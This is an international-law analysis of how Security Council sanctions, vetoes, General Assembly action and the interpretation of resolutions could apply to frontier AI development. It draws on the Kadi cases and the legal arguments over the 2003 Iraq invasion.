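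The judges also ruled that the authority may withhold secret evidence from the listed person for genuine security reasons, but not from the court. If the authority cannot or will not produce the evidence, the court decides the case on the remaining material.

### A developer frozen on secret evidence

A government might have secret intelligence that a foreign company is hiding a large training run. A Council committee could then list the company, and the EU and other UN members would freeze its assets. Nobody has applied these precedents to such a case, but the company would have several possible ways to challenge these measures.

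| Where it could go | What it could seek | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Council's sanctions committee | Removal from the UN list | If the committee works by consensus, any member can refuse. |
| The International Court of Justice | Nothing in its own name, since only states can sue there | Its home state would need a basis for suing another state. |
| The EU's courts | Annulment of the EU freeze | The UN listing and freezes elsewhere would continue. |
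| The European Court of Human Rights | A ruling against a European state for its own conduct | The company would normally have to try that state's courts first. |
| National courts outside Europe | Whatever domestic law allows | Some courts may give the government much more deference. |

The UN has an ombudsperson who reviews requests from people who want to be removed from the Al-Qaida list, but the Council can overrule the ombudsperson's recommendations. A company on a new AI list would have this option only if the Council extended it to that list.

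The company would probably lose in the EU's courts if its only complaint was that it had received no advance warning, because a developer might use the warning to move money and model weights. The company could demand the reasons afterwards and challenge the facts with chip records, electricity bills and training logs. If the government that supplied the intelligence refused to share it with the EU, the judges would compare a short UN summary with the company's records. The company would then have a good chance of winning unless other evidence supported the summary.

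Evidence might also become too old to justify a measure. In 2013 the judges said that evidence about Kadi's conduct in 1992 might have justified listing him in 2002, but was not enough by itself to justify keeping him on the list in 2008. An AI company could likewise argue that it had deleted the model or that newer systems had made it harmless. Because AI develops quickly, the company might be able to argue this within months.

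The company would have less success arguing generally that freezing property is disproportionate. In Kadi's case the judges accepted that fighting terrorism could justify severe restrictions, even ones that harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Whether they would treat AI risk as equally important might depend on how convincingly the Council had explained the threat. The judges also took into account that Kadi could ask for money to cover basic expenses, including utility bills. Drafters who copied that exemption for an AI developer might accidentally let the developer pay for electricity to continue training, so they would have to exclude power for large computing clusters.

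Even a complete victory would have limited effect. EU governments would still have a duty under the UN Charter to apply the UN freeze, and the EU could list the company again with better evidence. A company whose money and computers were mostly outside Europe might gain little. But if the EU did not restore its freeze, banks in one of the world's largest markets could deal with the company again, which could encourage the Council to disclose more evidence or remove the company from the list.

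### What the veto protects

These courts matter most to companies whose home government cannot stop the Council from acting. American and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to need them, because their governments can veto measures against them. France and the United Kingdom can protect their smaller AI industries in the same way.

The veto can also protect AI projects outside a permanent member's territory. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the United States could veto sanctions on the host country. A permanent member can also protect a partner whose AI project it has no direct stake in. It does not always need to cast a veto, because sponsors often weaken or withdraw a draft resolution that they expect to fail. For example, the sponsors of resolution 1540 removed the word "interdiction" from the draft after China objected.

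The best defence of the veto is that it keeps the Council from trying to coerce a nuclear-armed great power. An attempt to close an American or Chinese laboratory by force could cause a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Critics can reply that the veto exempts the projects that make controls necessary. Both points are sound, so the Council can give legal force to an agreement between the United States and China but cannot replace one.

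The two governments might agree more easily to restrain everyone else. For example, they could support a ban on frontier training in countries that do not already do it, which would exempt their own companies. Seven of the ten elected members could block such a resolution by abstaining or voting against it, because it would then fall short of the required nine votes even with all five permanent members in favour. Elected members could use this power to demand that any limits apply to the permanent members as well.

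### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

In November 1950, after the Soviet Union had blocked further Council action on Korea, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. It lets the Assembly recommend collective measures when there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. If the Assembly is not already meeting, nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto the request.

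The closest precedent for an AI embargo came in May 1951, when the Assembly recommended that states stop shipping arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. If a veto blocked action in the Council, the Assembly could similarly recommend that states stop supplying advanced chips to a country. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting, which would be difficult to obtain against a major trading partner.

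States would also be free to ignore an Assembly recommendation. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not. The Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI was also not binding. Chesterman notes that it only called on states and others to avoid AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other agreements, but a recommendation creates no Charter obligation. A state that had promised in a trade agreement to supply chips would therefore need some other legal excuse to join an embargo the Assembly recommended.

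The Assembly can sometimes do more than recommend. It terminated South Africa's mandate over Namibia, and the International Court of Justice accepted in its 1971 opinion that this decision had legal effect. But the UN had inherited supervision of that mandate, and it has no comparable authority over AI. Even in Namibia's case, the Assembly could not make South Africa leave and had to turn to the Council.

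The Court had dealt with the Assembly's role in peacekeeping in a 1962 advisory opinion, Certain Expenses. After vetoes blocked the Council from acting on the 1956 invasion of Egypt, the Assembly set up a peacekeeping force. The Soviet Union and others refused to pay for it, arguing that only the Council could create such a force. The Court held that the costs were valid UN expenses because the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", not exclusive. But Egypt had consented to the force, and the judges said only the Council could order coercive action.

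The Charter bans force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority, and the Assembly cannot amend the Charter by resolution. An Assembly recommendation could support a state that already had a right to defend itself, but probably could not create a right to attack. Supporters of a broader role for the Assembly can argue that Uniting for Peace expressly mentions armed force, and that Certain Expenses prevents the Assembly only from ordering states to fight, not from recommending that they do. Even so, Uniting for Peace would be weak authority for air strikes on a data centre, because it mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a dangerous training run would most likely count as a threat to the peace at most.

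## How much can be read into a vague resolution?

An AI resolution that survived the veto would probably be vague in places, because vague wording often allows governments with different aims to vote for the same text. They would then argue about its meaning. A state that wanted to bomb a data centre might claim the resolution permitted force without stating it, which lawyers call an implied authorisation. The UN Charter contains no rules for interpreting resolutions, so lawyers rely on two opinions of the International Court of Justice and competing theories, many of which grew out of disputes over Iraq.

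### How lawyers interpret a resolution

In paragraph 114 of its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the Court said that lawyers should carefully analyse a resolution's language and consider the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences. The Court was asking only whether a resolution was binding, but lawyers also use the passage to work out what a resolution permits. Byers (2004) points out in *Agreeing to Disagree* that the Court did not say which of these factors matters most.

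The Court added to this list in paragraph 94 of its 2010 Kosovo opinion. It held that the rules for interpreting treaties may provide guidance, but that resolutions differ from treaties because a single body adopts them by vote and they can bind states that had no part in drafting them. Interpreters may therefore need to consider what Council members said when they voted, other resolutions on the same issue, and how UN bodies and the affected states acted afterwards.

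Interpretation normally starts with the ordinary meaning of the words and the rest of the resolution. If these leave doubt, the resolution's purpose may settle it. In 1990 the Council called on states with naval forces in the "area" to enforce the embargo on Iraq, but did not define the area. According to Lobel and Ratner, the UN's deputy legal counsel advised that the word had to be interpreted from its context and the resolution's object and purpose. An AI resolution that referred to "large" training runs without defining the term would raise a similar question.

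The debates can rule out a reading that the words alone would allow, as the British and German assurances about resolution 1540 did. Related resolutions are sometimes better evidence, because they record what the whole Council agreed. In October 1992 the Council banned military flights over Bosnia but refused to authorise the use of force to uphold the ban. It did so only in March 1993, in a separate resolution. This suggests that the Council does not treat a ban as permission to enforce it militarily.

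Later practice also affects how a resolution can be read. If a sanctions committee spent years treating rented computing power as a supply of AI chips, and governments accepted this, it would be easier to read an embargo on "supply" broadly. One government's repeated claims would carry less weight.

Michael Wood, a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, set out a fuller method in a 1998 article, *The Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions*. As Byers quotes him, the aim is to give effect to the Council's intention as expressed by its words in the light of the surrounding circumstances. Wood would borrow from the treaty rules with caution, because he argued that the negotiations and political background often matter more for a resolution than for a treaty, and that "less importance should attach to the minutiae of language". By the time he returned to the subject in 2017, the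 Kosovo opinion had endorsed a similar mixture of treaty rules and Council practice.

One difficulty with Wood's approach is that the Council does much of its negotiating in private. Lobel and Ratner report that in 1998 a US State Department spokesman said the final wording of a resolution on Iraq mattered less than the private discussions about it. The target of a resolution and most of the states that have to carry it out are absent from such discussions and cannot check what anyone said. Public statements at the vote are fairer evidence, since other members can contradict them.

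### Why treaties and statutes are imperfect models

Governments that negotiate a treaty normally bind only themselves, so it makes sense to interpret it by their common intention. A Council resolution also binds states that never agreed to it, including the target state. For this reason, Jochen Frowein, a former director of the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg, concluded that a resolution means what a neutral observer would take it to mean, and that the private intentions of Council members should not be decisive.

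Statutes also bind people who did not write them, but specialists usually draft them and courts settle disputes about their meaning. The Council often works much faster, as it did with resolution 1373. Courts seldom get the chance to settle what a resolution means, and the Council can clarify one only by passing another, which a permanent member may veto.

Council members also leave some questions open deliberately. After the 1967 war in the Middle East, the English text of resolution 242 called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text referred to "the" occupied territories, which suggests all of them. Byers cites an account by the French lawyer Guy de Lacharrière that some delegates would accept only the English version and others only the French. Wood's method could not be used to identify the Council's common intention on this point, because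 the Council had none.

Such ambiguity suits both sides for different reasons. A government that is losing a negotiation can use vague language to limit its loss, and evenly matched governments can each use it to claim victory at home. For instance, the United States and China might agree to a resolution restraining "dangerous" AI projects because each expects to apply the word to the other's projects.

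### The drafting vocabulary

Diplomats negotiate over certain words because they know their usual effect. Security Council Report nevertheless describes interpretation as "a complex art", because the effect of a phrase also depends on the rest of the text and sometimes on the discussions.

| Wording | Usual effect | Where doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Decides" | Creates a duty for the states it addresses. | In 1973 the Council decided that Middle East peace talks should begin. Lawyers and governments have disputed whether this was binding. |
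| "Calls upon" | Asks states to act, usually without obliging them. | Its force varies with the context, and it has sometimes introduced a permission. |
| "Authorises" | Permits an act without requiring it. | The permission extends only to the stated purpose, which may be vague. |
| "All necessary means" or "all necessary measures" | Includes armed force when the Council authorises it. | A different verb or an added condition can change the effect. |
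| "Serious consequences" | Warns the target. | Some governments have treated it as support for force under an earlier resolution. |
| "Remains seized" | Keeps the subject on the Council's agenda. | Opponents of force cite it as a sign that the Council has reserved the next decision for itself. |

The verb alone does not always settle whether a resolution authorises force. In 1961 the Council only "urged" the UN to prevent civil war in the Congo, but it expressly included force as a last resort. In August 1992, in resolution 770, it "called upon" states to take all measures necessary to get humanitarian aid into Bosnia. Lobel and Ratner count that resolution among the Council's authorisations of force. India, China and Zimbabwe abstained because they objected to the lack of UN control over the operation, which suggests that they too thought the resolution permitted force.

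"Serious consequences" is the most disputed phrase in the table, because the Council used it in resolution 1441 (2002) before the invasion of Iraq. In ordinary English it is a threat that specifies neither the action nor who will take it. *Iraq and the Serious Consequences of Word Games* links the phrase to a series of warnings and American air strikes in the 1990s. A government that had seen this pattern could reasonably expect the United States to treat the phrase as a threat of force. But expecting a state to use force is different from authorising it to do so. *1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and Secondary Rules* criticises commentators for paying little attention, even in this famous case, to how to interpret the words, as opposed to what they should mean.

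The phrase "remains seized" is weak evidence by itself, because the Council ends most resolutions that way. It is stronger evidence when the Council adds that it will meet again to decide on further steps.

### The case for clear authorisation

Lobel and Ratner argue that states need clear authorisation from the Council before they use force, and that interpreters should read vague objectives narrowly. The authorisation should end, in their view, with a permanent ceasefire or when the authorised states complete their task and withdraw their forces permanently. They reason that the Charter allows force only as a last resort and in the common interest, and that Council control makes it harder for a state to use an authorisation for its own ends. They do not claim that the Council makes wiser decisions than individual governments.

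Vinuesa, a rapporteur for the Institut de Droit International (a learned society of international lawyers), describes an authorisation as a delegation of the Security Council's own powers under Article 42 of the UN Charter (*Authorization of the Use of Force by the United Nations*, 2009). This implies that a state acting on delegated authority cannot enlarge its own mandate.

Lobel and Ratner apply their rule more strictly to ends than to means. If the Council authorised force to drive an army out of a country, they would not let the coalition use that permission to overthrow the government that sent the army. They also sympathise with reading the permitted military methods narrowly, for example to exclude bombing bridges far from the fighting. But they accept that such a rule would be hard to apply, because many governments and scholars would say it interfered with the mission. The laws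 of war, including the rule of proportionality, would still limit the methods.

Frowein reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from the target state's sovereignty. Older treaty law presumed that states had not given up sovereign rights unless they clearly said so. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dropped that presumption, but Frowein would revive it for resolutions, so that force would be lawful only where the Council clearly authorised it.

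The European Court of Human Rights applied a comparable presumption in 2011, in the case of a man whom British forces had held without charge in Iraq for more than three years. The judges presumed that the Council did not intend to make states violate fundamental human rights, and looked for clear language to the contrary. The case concerned detention, so it supports Frowein's rule on force only by analogy.

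### The case for purpose and effectiveness

Defenders of broad readings start from the fact that the Council wants states to obey its demands. As Byers describes this approach, force is presumed to be permitted when the Council has identified a threat to the peace and imposed strict conditions on the state responsible, and that state has conspicuously failed to meet them. Clear evidence that the Council meant otherwise can rebut the presumption. The United States and the United Kingdom interpreted resolution 1441 this way.

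Suppose the Council found that one country's AI project threatened the peace and ordered the government to stop it and admit inspectors. If the government openly refused, a lawyer who favoured this approach would argue that the Council must have intended someone to enforce the order. Otherwise the government could keep training the system while the Council debated, and other governments would learn that they could ignore the Council's orders.

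Broad readings also take account of politics in the Council. The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato called it unrealistic to demand "unambiguous authorization", because governments often accept an operation that they will not publicly approve. For example, a vague 1991 resolution on repression in Iraq let China go along with a Western operation to protect civilians there. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US State Department lawyers Abram Chayes and Leonard Meeker argued that the Council's acquiescence could count as authorisation, just as the Council treats a permanent member's abstention as concurrence.

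Lobel and Ratner reply that a permanent member that abstains has presumably chosen to let the resolution pass, while nobody can presume the same about a Council that fails to condemn an attack. They add that the practice on abstentions is generally accepted, whereas implied authorisation never has been. Silence is also an unreliable sign of approval because a permanent member that attacks another state can veto any resolution condemning the attack.

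D'Amato applied this way of reading to the Council's resolution on Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The Council strongly condemned the attack, but he interpreted the resolution as covert support for it. If a condemnation can count as support, the wording of a resolution no longer limits anyone.

The concern about effectiveness is harder to answer. A clear-authorisation rule lets a permanent member vote for a demand and then veto any force to back it up. Lobel and Ratner answer that division over the objective is a reason for more debate before anyone uses force. That will not satisfy a government that thinks a dangerous training run will finish next week, but it fits the Charter better, because Article 42 leaves it to the Council to judge whether milder measures would be inadequate. Lobel and Ratner also point to American experience, in which presidents inferred permission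 for wars from budget laws and Congress's silence, and Congress gradually lost influence over decisions to go to war.

The objection to broad readings is weaker when force is not involved. If the Council banned the supply of AI chips to a country, reading "supply" to include renting chips remotely would serve the ban's purpose without exposing anyone to attack. Frowein's presumption might still count against this reading, because the ban would then restrict cloud companies in every state, but a mistake would do less harm than one that led to the use of force.

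### Byers's defence of deliberate ambiguity

Byers prefers the narrow approach, but he thinks vague resolutions can protect the law through what he calls "legal damage control". In his account of resolution 1441, governments that opposed an invasion of Iraq knew the United States was likely to invade anyway. If it had relied only on a right to attack before a threat became imminent, and other governments had supported it, customary law might have changed to allow such attacks generally. The vague resolution gave the United States a more limited justification, so the dispute was about one resolution on Iraq.

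Someone who insists on clear authorisation could object that ambiguity helps whichever state is ready to act, because its opponents keep their legal argument but do not stop the attack. Lobel and Ratner anticipated compromises of this kind, and would presume the narrower reading unless clear evidence showed that the Council intended the broader one. Under that rule, a vague text would give an attacker much less cover, and so would serve the purpose Byers describes less well.

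Defenders of broad readings could object that Council members who knew how the United States would interpret the text, and voted for it anyway, have little ground to complain when it acts on that interpretation. Byers can answer that the United States also knew how the other members would interpret it. Both sides had agreed to disagree, so neither reading became the Council's view.

His argument depends on the damage staying limited to one case, and he admits it might not. The vaguer a rule is, the more influence powerful states have over how others apply it, and over time the United States might get its preferred method of interpretation accepted. Governments have responded by drafting more carefully, and Byers notes that the Council worded its first major resolution after the invasion very tightly.

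A vague resolution on a frontier AI project might keep a state from claiming a new general right to attack any computing project it feared. But where force is at issue, the clear-authorisation rule is still the better guide to what the text permits, because international law prohibits force by default and the target had no say in the wording. Byers explains well why governments accept ambiguity, but his theory does not make an ambiguous clause an authorisation to use force.

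### Why a permission can outlast its support

An authorisation of force with no end date can be hard to end, because withdrawing it takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Suppose the Security Council authorised force against a country's AI project and the country later complied. Even if the other fourteen members wanted to end the authorisation, a permanent member that wanted to keep bombing could veto their resolution.

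David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this the "reverse veto". A permanent member normally uses its veto to stop the Council from acting, but here it would use the veto to keep an old decision in effect. A reverse veto can also keep sanctions in place, as it could with the oil embargo on Iraq. The consequences are worse when the Council has authorized force, because the authorization exempts states from the Charter's most basic prohibition.

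If an authorisation has an end date, the states that want to extend it, rather than those that want to stop it, must find nine votes and avoid a veto. In Somalia, the Council authorised an expanded UN force for an initial period ending on 31 October 1993. Mexico criticised the 1994 authorisation of force in Haiti for having no time frame.

Caron also proposed that the Council could change the voting rule in the resolution itself, for example by providing that the authorisation would end if any nine members voted to end it. One objection is that the Council cannot set aside the veto that the Charter gives the permanent members. Lobel and Ratner compare this objection to a 1983 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not avoid the president's veto by reserving a power to cancel executive decisions. They reply that the Charter has no comparable separation of powers, and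 that the reasons for the veto do not apply to ending an authorisation. The snapback procedure for Iran is some evidence that the Council can include such a mechanism in a resolution.

If the drafters forgot to include an end date, a narrow reading would help because the permission to use force would expire once its purpose was met, without a vote. But the state using force may deny that the purpose has been met, and the Council could overrule that state only with a resolution, which the state might veto.

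The asymmetry also counts against narrow readings. If interpreters read a clause too narrowly, the states that want to act need a new authorisation, and a veto can block that too. A deadlock leaves the ban on force in place under Lobel and Ratner's approach, and the permission in place under the broad approach. The first outcome is easier to defend when the permission is to bomb another country.

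### Three invented AI clauses

Suppose the Council has cited Chapter VII, found that certain AI projects threaten the peace, and is considering the three hypothetical clauses below.

#### "Calls upon" states to take all necessary measures

The first clause "calls upon states to take all necessary measures, in accordance with international law, to prevent the training of AI systems that could cause mass casualties".

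The clause encourages governments to take steps that are already legal, such as passing licensing laws, sharing intelligence or stopping chip exports where their trade agreements allow it. It gives them no new right to bomb a data centre, because its reference to international law keeps the ban on force in place. This condition is the main difference from the Bosnian aid resolution of 1992, which had nothing similar.

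A state that already claimed to be acting in self-defence would still quote "all necessary measures" as a sign of the Council's support. The Council used similar wording against Islamic State in resolution 2249 (2015). In *Condoning the Use of Force*, Johnstone distinguishes authorising force from condoning it, and argues that the Council can endorse a controversial interpretation of the law by condoning an attack. The clause might therefore help a state defend a disputed claim of self-defence, though it does not create one. The sponsors could reduce this risk by stating in the text or before the vote that the clause authorises no force.

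#### "Decides" that states shall prevent certain training runs

The second clause "decides that all states shall prevent, in their territory, any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that international inspectors have not approved".

This clause is binding, so a government that knowingly let an unapproved run continue would breach the Charter, whatever its own laws allowed. But other states could not enforce the clause with air strikes. The Bosnian flight ban is a good precedent, since the Council banned the flights months before it authorised anyone to stop them by force.

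The resolution should not be read as permitting force, even against a government that openly refuses to comply, because the Council chose a verb that imposes a duty and could have added one that gives a permission. A supporter of broad readings might still argue that open refusal met all three conditions for presuming that permission. There would be more room for disagreement about the duty itself. If a company in one country trained a model on rented machines in another, the words "in their territory" would clearly cover the second country but perhaps not the first. The clause also does not settle whether a developer could split the work into several runs below the threshold. A purposive reading would count the runs together, but a strict textual reading might not.

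#### "Authorises" all necessary means against a named facility

The third clause "authorises member states to use all necessary means to stop the training of AI systems at the Alder facility", an imaginary data centre.

This clause permits force, including air strikes, but does not require it. The permission covers stopping training at one place, and would not extend to overthrowing the government or attacking a second data centre that the developer used as a backup. A lawyer who interprets the clause by its purpose could reply that destroying one building achieves little if the developer can resume elsewhere from a copy of the model. The Council would have good reason to name the second site on those grounds, but the argument is a weak basis for a coalition to add it on its own authority.

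The means are more open to dispute. Bombing the power station that supplies Alder might stop the training, but it might also cut power to a hospital. The clause does not exclude the attack, so its legality would depend mainly on the laws of war.

It would also be hard to tell when the permission ended. If the operator paused the run for a week, the purpose would not be met, just as a short lull in fighting is not a permanent ceasefire. If inspectors confirmed that the operator had removed the chips, the permission would end under Lobel and Ratner's approach, and a later attack would need new authority. A coalition might answer that the operator could reinstall the chips within days. The drafters could prevent much of this argument by making the authorisation expire after 90 days unless the Council renewed it, and by stating what evidence would end it sooner.

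## Did earlier resolutions authorise the 2003 invasion of Iraq?

Earlier resolutions probably did not authorise the invasion, although the claim that they did is the most fully developed case for an implied authorisation of force. The United States, the United Kingdom and a few allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 after failing to get a new Security Council resolution. They said that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire and that this had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Lawyers call this the revival argument. A government that wanted to enforce an AI inspection regime by bombing would probably use this argument first.

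### The words of the three resolutions

In resolution 678 of 29 November 1990, the Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. After that date, states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to uphold resolution 660, which demanded the withdrawal, and "all subsequent relevant resolutions". They could also use those means "to restore international peace and security in the area". The text had no end date, as Fry notes in *Remaining Valid*.

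The coalition freed Kuwait on 27 February 1991. In resolution 687 of 3 April, the Council declared that a formal ceasefire between Iraq and both Kuwait and the states cooperating with Kuwait would take effect once Iraq accepted the resolution's terms. These included disarmament under inspection. In the closing paragraph, the Council decided to take "such further steps as may be required" to implement the resolution.

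Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. To get them back in, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)* under Chapter VII on 8 November 2002. Its preamble recalls the 1990 authorisation and the terms of the ceasefire.

| Paragraph of resolution 1441 | What the Council decided or recalled |
|---|---|
| 1 | Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, including those in resolution 687. |
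| 2 | Iraq gets "a final opportunity to comply", under a stricter inspection regime. |
| 4 | False statements in Iraq's declarations and any failure to cooperate fully "shall constitute a further material breach". They "will be reported to the Council for assessment". |
| 11 | The chief inspectors must report any interference or failure to disarm immediately. |
| 12 | On receiving a report, the Council will meet at once "to consider the situation and the need for full compliance". |
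| 13 | The Council has repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences". |

### The revival argument step by step

Taft and Buchwald (2003), in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, set out the American version as lawyers at the US State Department. The British version comes from Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, who advised Prime Minister Tony Blair in a secret paper of 7 March 2003. The government released it two years later, and The Guardian's *Full text* (2005) reproduces it. The shared argument runs as follows:

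1. Resolution 678 authorised force to restore peace in the area, as well as to free Kuwait.
2. Resolution 687 suspended this authorisation without ending it, and made the ceasefire depend on Iraq's disarmament.
3. A material breach of the ceasefire terms destroys the basis of the ceasefire and revives the authorisation.
4. In resolution 1441 the Council found a material breach, offered Iraq a last chance, and decided in advance that failure to cooperate fully would be a further breach.
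5. Iraq did not cooperate fully.
6. The Council had to meet and discuss this, which it did, but it did not have to decide anything. States could therefore use force again.

### The air strikes of 1993 and 1998

Governments had used the argument before. In January 1993 the Council's president issued statements condemning particular Iraqi breaches of the ceasefire terms, and American, British and French aircraft then bombed missile sites in southern Iraq. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said the next day that the raid had a mandate under resolution 678. Taft and Buchwald stress the participation of France, which later called the 2003 invasion unlawful. But France objected to another American raid that month on the grounds that it exceeded the UN resolutions, according to a press report cited by Lobel and Ratner.

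Military action had much less support in 1998. In March the Council warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it obstructed inspectors again, and in November it condemned a "flagrant violation" by Iraq. The United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq for four days in December. The US mission argued that the Council had found such breaches before and did not need to repeat the finding every time. Russia and China condemned the strikes. During the crisis earlier that year, most Council members had opposed military action, as had Egypt, Syria and Pakistan, all members of the 1991 coalition.

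These precedents give mixed support to the claim that earlier resolutions authorised the invasion. In 1993 the Secretary-General and three permanent members accepted a limited raid. By 1998 two permanent members were acting on a reading of the resolutions that most of the Council rejected. Neither operation resembled the invasion and occupation of a country.

### Did the authorisation outlast the war?

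The text of resolution 678 gives the argument some support. It mentions peace in the area, which the Council did not need to do if it wanted only to free Kuwait. Read literally, it also allowed the coalition to use force to uphold resolution 687, which is "subsequent" to resolution 660.

The opposing view is that the Council meant only the resolutions it had already adopted by November 1990, all of which concerned the occupation of Kuwait. Otherwise it would have authorised force in support of resolutions not yet written. Lobel and Ratner's rule against reading broad objectives into an authorisation leads to the same conclusion.

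Fry, who thinks the invasion was legal, argues that both sides have overlooked resolution 686 of 2 March 1991. The Council adopted it between the end of the fighting and the formal ceasefire, and said that the authorisation would "remain valid" while Iraq carried out certain demands, including returning prisoners and stolen property. In 2002 the Council was still complaining that Iraq had not accounted for missing people or returned Kuwaiti property. Fry therefore concludes that the authorisation never lapsed.

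This is a careful reading of one resolution, but it would have allowed the coalition to invade at any time in twelve years over unreturned property. On Byers's more natural reading, the two resolutions together ended the authorisation. The Council kept it in force for a transitional period, then replaced it with a ceasefire and reserved further steps for itself. Resolution 687 follows the same pattern on the Kuwaiti border, where the Council undertook to take "all necessary measures" itself rather than leave the matter to individual states.

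### Whose ceasefire was it?

Taft and Buchwald compare the ceasefire to an armistice between armies. Under the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare, if one side seriously violates an armistice, the other may denounce it. On this view, the coalition states could resume fighting when Iraq broke the ceasefire terms, because they had fought the war and resolution 687 expressly covered them.

Critics treat the ceasefire as an arrangement between Iraq and the Council, because the Council wrote the terms, Iraq sent its acceptance to the UN, and no coalition general could have waived the disarmament duties. On this view, only the Council could respond to a breach by restoring the permission to fight. The Hague rule also predates the UN Charter. States had a broad freedom to go to war in 1907, whereas the coalition's right to attack Iraq in 2003 depended on the Council.

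The British government accepted part of this objection. Goldsmith wrote that because the Council had set the ceasefire conditions, it was for the Council to assess whether Iraq had broken them.

### Who could declare a material breach?

The United States held that a breach was an objective fact that any state could establish for itself. Goldsmith told Blair that he knew of no other government that agreed, according to *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the official British Iraq Inquiry chaired by Sir John Chilcot.

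On the British view, the Council had to find a breach serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire, so the legal case for the invasion depended on resolution 1441. Paragraph 1 contained such a finding, but paragraph 2 suspended the effect of that finding by giving Iraq a final opportunity to comply. Goldsmith thought the resolution was unclear about what would happen if Iraq failed to take it.

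Those who favoured an invasion read paragraph 4 as settling in advance that any failure to "cooperate fully" would be a material breach, after which the Council only had to "consider" the situation. France and Russia had proposed that the Council should have to "decide" what to do next, but failed to get the change. They had reason to want it, because France knew how the United States would use the phrase "material breach". Taft and Buchwald cite press reports from October 2002 in which French officials called the phrase a hidden trigger for war.

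Opponents relied on the end of paragraph 4, which said that breaches would go to the Council "for assessment". The Council would have little to assess if every lapse automatically revived a permission to invade. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, had told Parliament that a material breach meant something significant. Somebody therefore had to judge whether Iraq's conduct was significant enough, and on the British government's own theory only the Council could do so.

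Under the American reading, as Goldsmith himself pointed out, the invasion could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed force after the discussion, which would make the discussion a formality. This is the reading's worst consequence, and it is very hard to reconcile with a Charter that leaves enforcement to the Council.

### What members said when they voted

The record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) supports the opponents' case, though less decisively than they sometimes suggest. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", and his British colleague, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, also denied any automaticity. But both promised only that the Council would discuss a further breach. Negroponte added that if the Council then failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state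 from enforcing earlier UN resolutions.

Other members went further. Mexico said force required "prior explicit authorization" from the Council, and Ireland said any action was for the Council to decide. Colombia said the resolution did not authorise force. Syria said no one should read it as authorising any state to use force, and that the sponsors had assured Syria they would not use it as a pretext for an attack. France said the Council would assess how serious any violations were and draw the appropriate conclusions.

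China, France and Russia also issued a joint statement saying that the resolution did not allow the automatic use of force. Fletcher (2002), in *Did the Security Council's Recent Iraq Resolution Violate the U.N. Charter*, argues that if three members with vetoes say they have not authorised force, it is hard to claim that the Council has. He also suggests that the other ten members, not counting the two sponsors, may have accepted automatic force, since they did not join the statement. The meeting record counts against this, since Mexico, Ireland, Syria and Colombia were among the ten.

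The best evidence on the other side comes from private diplomacy. Byers cites reports that in February 2003 the French ambassador in Washington urged the Americans to drop their plan for a second resolution and rely on their own interpretation of resolution 1441. If the reports are accurate, France expected the disagreement and preferred it to an open defeat for one side, but its advice would not amount to an admission that the American interpretation was correct. Goldsmith had only a couple of telegrams to support the American account of what France had accepted, and he doubted that a court would admit such evidence.

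### The attempt to get a second resolution

On 7 March the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain proposed a draft resolution that did not mention force. Under it, Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. As with snapback, any permanent member could have brought about that result by vetoing a finding that Iraq had complied. Goldsmith had advised that a resolution did not need to authorise force expressly, as long as it established that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity.

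The sponsors never put the draft to a vote. They lacked a majority, and France had announced that it would veto any ultimatum. Blair had told President Bush that with nine votes he could treat an invasion as legally acceptable despite a French veto. Goldsmith rejected this, writing that there were no grounds for ignoring even an "unreasonable" veto.

FPRI's *Illegal?* (2003), an analysis from an American think tank, argues that the failed attempt to obtain a new resolution weakened the claim that the old authorisation was enough, at least politically. Taft and Buchwald reply that the United States wanted the resolution to increase pressure on Iraq, and that the lack of one did not reduce what the Council had already authorised. They have a point legally, since a government may ask for confirmation of a right it already has.

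### From a reasonable case to a plain one

On 7 March Goldsmith concluded that there was "a reasonable case" for reviving the authorisation without another resolution. He meant an argument with a reasonable prospect in court, though not necessarily a better one than the opposing argument. He warned that a court might well disagree and that a second resolution was the safest course. He also wrote that the case would need hard evidence of non-compliance, and that the inspectors' views on this would be highly significant.

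Four days later the head of the armed forces, Admiral Boyce, and the government's senior civil service lawyer asked for a clear answer. On 13 March Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that an invasion would be lawful. His office then asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches, and on 15 March Blair's private secretary replied that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view".

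Goldsmith published his position on 17 March in a written parliamentary answer. He based the authority to use force on the combined effect of the three resolutions, as The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq* reports. He now called it "plain" that Iraq had failed to comply. The steps of his argument were much the same as before, but he left out the rival interpretation, the risk of losing in court and the advice to seek another resolution. He also did not say how the government knew that Iraq had missed its final opportunity.

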